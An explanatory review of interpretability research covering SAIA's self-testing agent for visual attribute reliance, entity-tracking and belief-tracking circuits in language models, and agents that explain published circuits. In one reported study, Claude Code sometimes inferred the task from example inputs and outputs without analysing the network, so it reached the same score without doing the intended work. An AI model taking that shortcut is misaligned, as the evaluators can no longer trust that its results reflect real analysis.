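SAIA adds a check before the agent can finish. Christy Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built SAIA on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and described it in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. The agent looks for features that an image model depends on when it recognises something. For example, a vase detector might give a higher score to vases that contain flowers.

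SAIA begins with experiments like MAIA's. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All 20 contain the object, but only the first ten have the suspected feature. If the two groups' scores are too close, SAIA receives the results and starts another round. In one run it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. In the test, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its explanation. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, with a limit of ten.

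To test SAIA, Li and colleagues made 130 models with 18 kinds of planted dependency, including colour, material, background, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with a second program that checks for the planted feature and lowers the score if it is missing. The paper inconsistently describes the setting that controls how much the score drops, but the experiments compare a strong dependency with a weaker one.

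Li and colleagues compared SAIA with a MILAN-style method, a MAIA-style agent, and the best result from ten such agents working separately. The MAIA-style agent had the same tools and language model as SAIA, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the self-test. SAIA's explanations predicted the models' scores better than those of any alternative, and their predictions improved from round to round. However, this measure of predictive accuracy works almost exactly like SAIA's own test, so some improvement was to be expected.

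A comparison with the planted answers is more independent. GPT-4 was given the true dependency and two explanations, and picked the closer one. For strong dependencies, it picked SAIA's explanation over those of the three alternatives 59% to 62% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% expected from an even match.

The difference was larger when a model had two planted features. Li and colleagues built five models that gave a full score only when both features were present, as in an image of a wooden bench on a beach. Five others needed only one of the two. The table shows the number of models in which each agent found both features, one or neither.

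| Features needed | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Both | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Either | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Either | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |

SAIA found both features in 80% of the models that needed both, but in only 20% of those for which either was enough. Each group had five models, so one more success or failure would change a result by 20 percentage points, but the pattern still makes sense. If a bench detector needs both wood and a beach, an explanation that mentions only wood will wrongly predict high scores for wooden benches indoors, and the self-test will reveal the mistake. If either feature is enough, wooden benches will score high as predicted, and the test will reveal the missing feature only if some of the other benches happen to be on a beach.

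SAIA also did worse on dependencies that contradict stereotypes, such as an apron detector that prefers men, though more rounds still helped. Li and colleagues suspect that Claude's expectations limit which hypotheses it considers. SAIA handled faulty tools better. When the researchers made half of the calls to the image generator return unrelated pictures, it detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials.

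### From planted answers to real networks

Planted answers let researchers count an agent's mistakes, which they can't do with an ordinary network. They also make the task easier to define, because each of SAIA's test models has one or two dependencies that a researcher chose and described in advance. A trained network may depend slightly on dozens of features, including some that have no name. Researchers can avoid planting answers by comparing an agent with human experts, but Haklay and colleagues found that expert explanations can be subjective or incomplete.

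Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models. It reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories. YOLOv8, an object detector they tested for use in self-driving cars, seemed to rely on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and to favour cyclists seen from behind or at an angle. To check these findings, the researchers picked real photographs with and without each feature.

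The scores differed in the expected direction every time, but by very different amounts. In photographs, CLIP's average score for teachers was 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without, a smaller gap than in the generated pictures (0.22 and 0.17). YOLOv8's score for pedestrians fell from 0.49 to 0.07 without a crosswalk, a larger drop than in the generated pictures (0.54 to 0.33). Its score for cyclists also fell more in photographs (0.18 to 0.03) than in the generated pictures (0.35 to 0.32).

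The photographs confirm that the features SAIA named are associated with higher scores, but they are weaker evidence that those features cause the difference. People away from crosswalks may also be further from the camera or partly hidden, and either could lower YOLOv8's score. The much larger gaps in real photographs suggest that such factors contributed. A stronger test would change only the crosswalk in a photograph.

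### Later use of MAIA

In 2025, Lopez Camuñas, Li, Rott Shaham and colleagues presented OpenMAIA, a version of the agent based on open-source models, at a NeurIPS workshop. Other researchers have since used MAIA. In October 2026, Stammer, Rao and colleagues used a MAIA agent in *ANYBOTTLE* to name the concepts in a type of classifier that people can inspect. The classifier measures how strongly each concept is present in an input, then bases its answer on those measurements alone. The concepts are found automatically, so they start out without names.

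Earlier methods often named such concepts by finding the words that best matched their pictures. A MAIA agent can also generate or edit pictures to check, for instance, whether a concept depends on colour or shape. Using an agent would be impractical for the thousands of concepts in a typical collection, but AnyBottle often needs only a few dozen. Stammer and colleagues treat the agent's names as a first pass that a person should still check, and they list verifying them as an open problem.

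## Experiments on language models and a test of automated explanations

Except in a 2026 study, Rott Shaham and her colleagues designed their experiments on language models themselves instead of leaving them to an agent like MAIA. In most of these experiments they change something inside the model, but in one study they look only at what the model writes.

### Drawing with code

Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, asked how much a model trained only on text knows about what things look like. Such a model cannot produce pictures directly, so they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write programs that draw them. The requests ranged from simple shapes to 1,000 common objects and 1,000 scenes. The researchers scored each drawing by how highly CLIP ranked the right caption among all the captions in the same category.

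The models could draw quite complex scenes, including a birthday cake shaped like a car, but they struggled with textures, exact shapes and digits. When the researchers repeatedly told GPT-3.5 that its code was inaccurate and asked it to improve the code, its scores came close to GPT-4's after 20 rounds. Revising a drawing this way worked better than picking the best of 20 separate attempts.

The models were much worse at recognising drawings. People drew objects and scenes in a program that recorded each step as code, and the models had to choose the right description from five. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-4 scored 23% on objects and 21% on scenes, and GPT-3.5 scored 23% on objects and 38% on scenes. Sharma and colleagues conclude that models can fail to recognise things they draw well. But the recorded code lacked the comments and variable names that often reveal what a program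 draws, so the low scores may partly reflect the difficulty of reading unfamiliar code.

The researchers also trained an image network on 1.3 million pictures made by blending 80,000 of the models' drawings. With a simple classifier on top, trained on real photographs, it classified 36% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 4% for an untrained network and 56% for one trained on real photographs of places. The drawings therefore contained visual information that carried over to photographs. Both language models are now long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

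SketchAgent also draws with a language model. *VideoSketcher* (2026), a later paper on sketching, describes SketchAgent as working sequentially and not being limited to a fixed list of subjects.

### How researchers intervene inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and it "attends" most to the tokens it takes the most information from. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task.

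Researchers often test a component of a language model with activation patching, which replaces the component's output with the value it had on a different text. If the model's answer changes, the new answer gives a clue to what information the component carried.

A model should complete the prompt "The apple is in Box C, the coin is in Box D. Box C contains the" with "apple". A researcher could replace a head's output on this prompt with its output on a second one, "The shoe is in Box K, the lamp is in Box M. Box M contains the". The answer should change to "lamp" if the head carries the object itself, or to "coin" if it carries the object's place in the list, because the coin comes second in the original prompt.

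### What fine-tuning changes

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues studied fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on more specialised data. They tested LLaMA-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it on prompts like these, a task known as entity tracking. Each prompt listed seven boxes, so guessing would score 14%.

Prakash and colleagues worked backwards from LLaMA-7B's answer. They found the attention heads that affected it directly, then the heads that fed into those, and removed any that contributed little. This left a circuit of 72 heads. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average value. They then ran the same test on the fine-tuned models, using the same 72 heads.

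| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72-head circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (small set of added weights) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero. The two models trained on arithmetic had become much better at tracking boxes, and the old circuit still accounted for 88% or 89% of their accuracy.

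The researchers then used patching to study what each group of heads does. One finds the position of the right object in the list, another passes that position on, and a third, the "value fetchers", uses it to retrieve the object. The researchers could not establish the role of a fourth group. The three known roles were the same in all four models.

To locate the improvement, the researchers copied activations from the arithmetic models into LLaMA-7B on the same prompt. Copying the value fetchers' output raised LLaMA-7B to the arithmetic models' accuracy. The value fetchers come last and their output reflects any improvement made earlier, so this does not prove that the fetching step itself improved. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially, which suggests some of the improvement came before the fetching step.

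Most of this evidence fits the title's claim that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms, but the circuits in the arithmetic models had also grown. When the researchers searched for circuits in these models from scratch, they found 175 heads, which included roughly the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of how models copy text, similarly found that circuits extracted under different conditions had different parts but worked almost interchangeably. It warns against treating any one circuit as the only possible account of a mechanism, and that applies to the 72 heads too.

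Prakash and colleagues also suggest that developing base models carefully could greatly reduce the risk that fine-tuning introduces dangerous behaviour. Their study covers only one task and one base model, which is too little evidence for such a broad suggestion.

Their method for working out the heads' roles came from an earlier workshop paper. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) specified how a model's answer should change under particular patches, then had an algorithm search for a small set of components that produced those changes. In LLaMA-13B, the algorithm picked 10 of 1,640 components as the ones that retrieve a variable's value in simple arithmetic. When these components were patched from a problem where the variable had a different value, the answer changed to match 84% of the time. When only the operation differed,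 such as minus instead of plus, the answer correctly stayed the same 82% of the time. They checked only the first digit of each answer.

### Tracking what characters believe

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to short stories about people. Rott Shaham is sixth of the eight authors, which suggests a supporting role. The team studied Llama-3-70B most closely and repeated the work on a larger and a smaller model.

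In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The experiments suggest that the model solves it in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup beside the mark for "second drink".
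3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it finds the matching marks and retrieves "second drink".
4. It uses "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee".

The researchers call each retrieval a lookback and compare it to following a pointer, which in programming is a stored location that a program uses to fetch data when needed. Here the model follows two pointers in a row, the first to the drink's place in the order and the second to the word itself.

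To test this, they used pairs of stories like one in *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, a summary of the work on the ICLR conference website. In the second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The researchers copied activations at the last token from this story into the original story. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The explanation predicts this mistake, because the copied activations carried "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

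This is strong evidence for the two lookbacks, at least on the 80 examples per experiment, all of which the model had answered correctly. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, because in the example, "What did Carla put in the cup?" has the same answer as the question about her belief, so the model could answer both by ordinary entity tracking.

Beliefs matter more when the story says that one character can watch the other. Prakash and colleagues found signs of a third lookback that links the observer to the person being watched. They could not determine exactly what information it retrieves because their stories had only two characters. This lookback is the least certain part of the mechanism, although it is the part most specific to beliefs. The researchers caution that none of this is evidence of conscious reasoning.

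### An agent re-analyses published circuits

In their March 2026 preprint, Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent could work out the role of every component in a circuit. For each of six published analyses, including the entity-tracking one, they gave the agent a list of the circuit's components without their roles.

The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It could check which tokens a head attends to, see which words the head's output favours, and patch activations. After each round of experiments it proposed several hypotheses and designed new tests. Across repeated runs on all six circuits, it made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. Claude then grouped the components by role, and GPT-5 judged which published description each explanation matched best.

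The agent often agreed with the experts, but overall it did no better than a much simpler baseline, in which Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its explanation in a single pass. Haklay and colleagues argue that this comparison is a poor test of either system.

The published explanations may be incomplete. An earlier study had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The value fetchers did not always fit their description either: 28 of the 40 attended most to the correct object on fewer than half of 500 prompts, and one did so on only 2%. The label may describe the group better than it describes each head. LLaMA-7B also gets about a third of these prompts wrong, which could account for some of the mismatch.

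Comparing only the conclusions also hides how each system reached them. The agent wrote new prompts to test whether a head's behaviour carried over, for instance from people to companies. The baseline could not run any tests, but both systems received the same credit for a correct answer.

Claude may also have memorised some answers. In one of the six tasks, a language model has to complete a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about the well-known circuit for this task, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it guessed a broadly similar mechanism.

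To find out how much memory mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results for the Mary and John task with a shuffled version of the same results. If Claude had relied on memory alone, the shuffled results would have made little difference. Accuracy held steady until they made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply for both systems, so both were using the evidence. The steady accuracy at lower proportions is harder to interpret, because Claude could have been drawing on memory or recognising the real pattern despite the shuffled results.

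### The swap test

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They exchange the weights that decide where a head attends (KQ) and those that decide what it passes on (OV) separately, and define the distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ as

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\Big)$$

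The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token change after each swap. The researchers then calculate a silhouette score for each grouping of heads. For one head, the score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. The average over all heads ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative average means heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

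| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

On entity tracking, the agent's groups scored better than random ones but well below the published ones and slightly below the baseline's. The swap test therefore supports the 2024 paper's grouping of heads, even though the same preprint questions that paper's description of the value fetchers. Both findings can hold because heads can be interchangeable without performing the function attributed to them.

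For the same reason, a good score does not show that an explanation is right; two heads that hardly affect the output would also look interchangeable. In four of the five circuits, groupings with better scores tended to agree more with the published ones, but this gives the test limited support when the published analyses are in doubt. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

Four of the preprint's eight authors, including Rott Shaham, also wrote the entity-tracking paper, so they are questioning their own description of a circuit as well as a common way of judging agents.

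### Circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) avoids the problem of memorised answers in a different way. It uses 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting, so the true role of each component is known. As in the Pitfalls study, the agent receives the circuit and must explain it. It observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervening, with up to three attempts.

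| Language model | Task described correctly | Component's type correct | Code ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 76% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 79% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 74% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25% | 67% | 62% |

The scores for component type overstate performance, because there are only five types and always choosing the most common would score 44%. Written descriptions of the components were less reliable, and the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. The three strongest models nearly always based their first hypothesis on what they had observed. They failed more often at testing it, either because the experiment did not address the whole hypothesis or because the code did not run. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed.

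In the June study, skipping the tests lowered the share of tasks described correctly by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Haklay and colleagues found no consistent benefit from letting an agent experiment, but their single-pass baseline already had results from patching, whereas the untested hypotheses in the June study were based only on observation.

Khan and colleagues also found that two agents can get the same score by very different methods. On 31 of the circuits, they compared their agent with Claude Code, a general programming agent running on the same language model. Both described the task correctly 77% of the time, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

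The circuits averaged about two components each, so the team also tested a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had described the most tasks correctly in the small networks, got seven of the ten wrong. It often described a component as causing the answer when the component's activity was only correlated with the answer.
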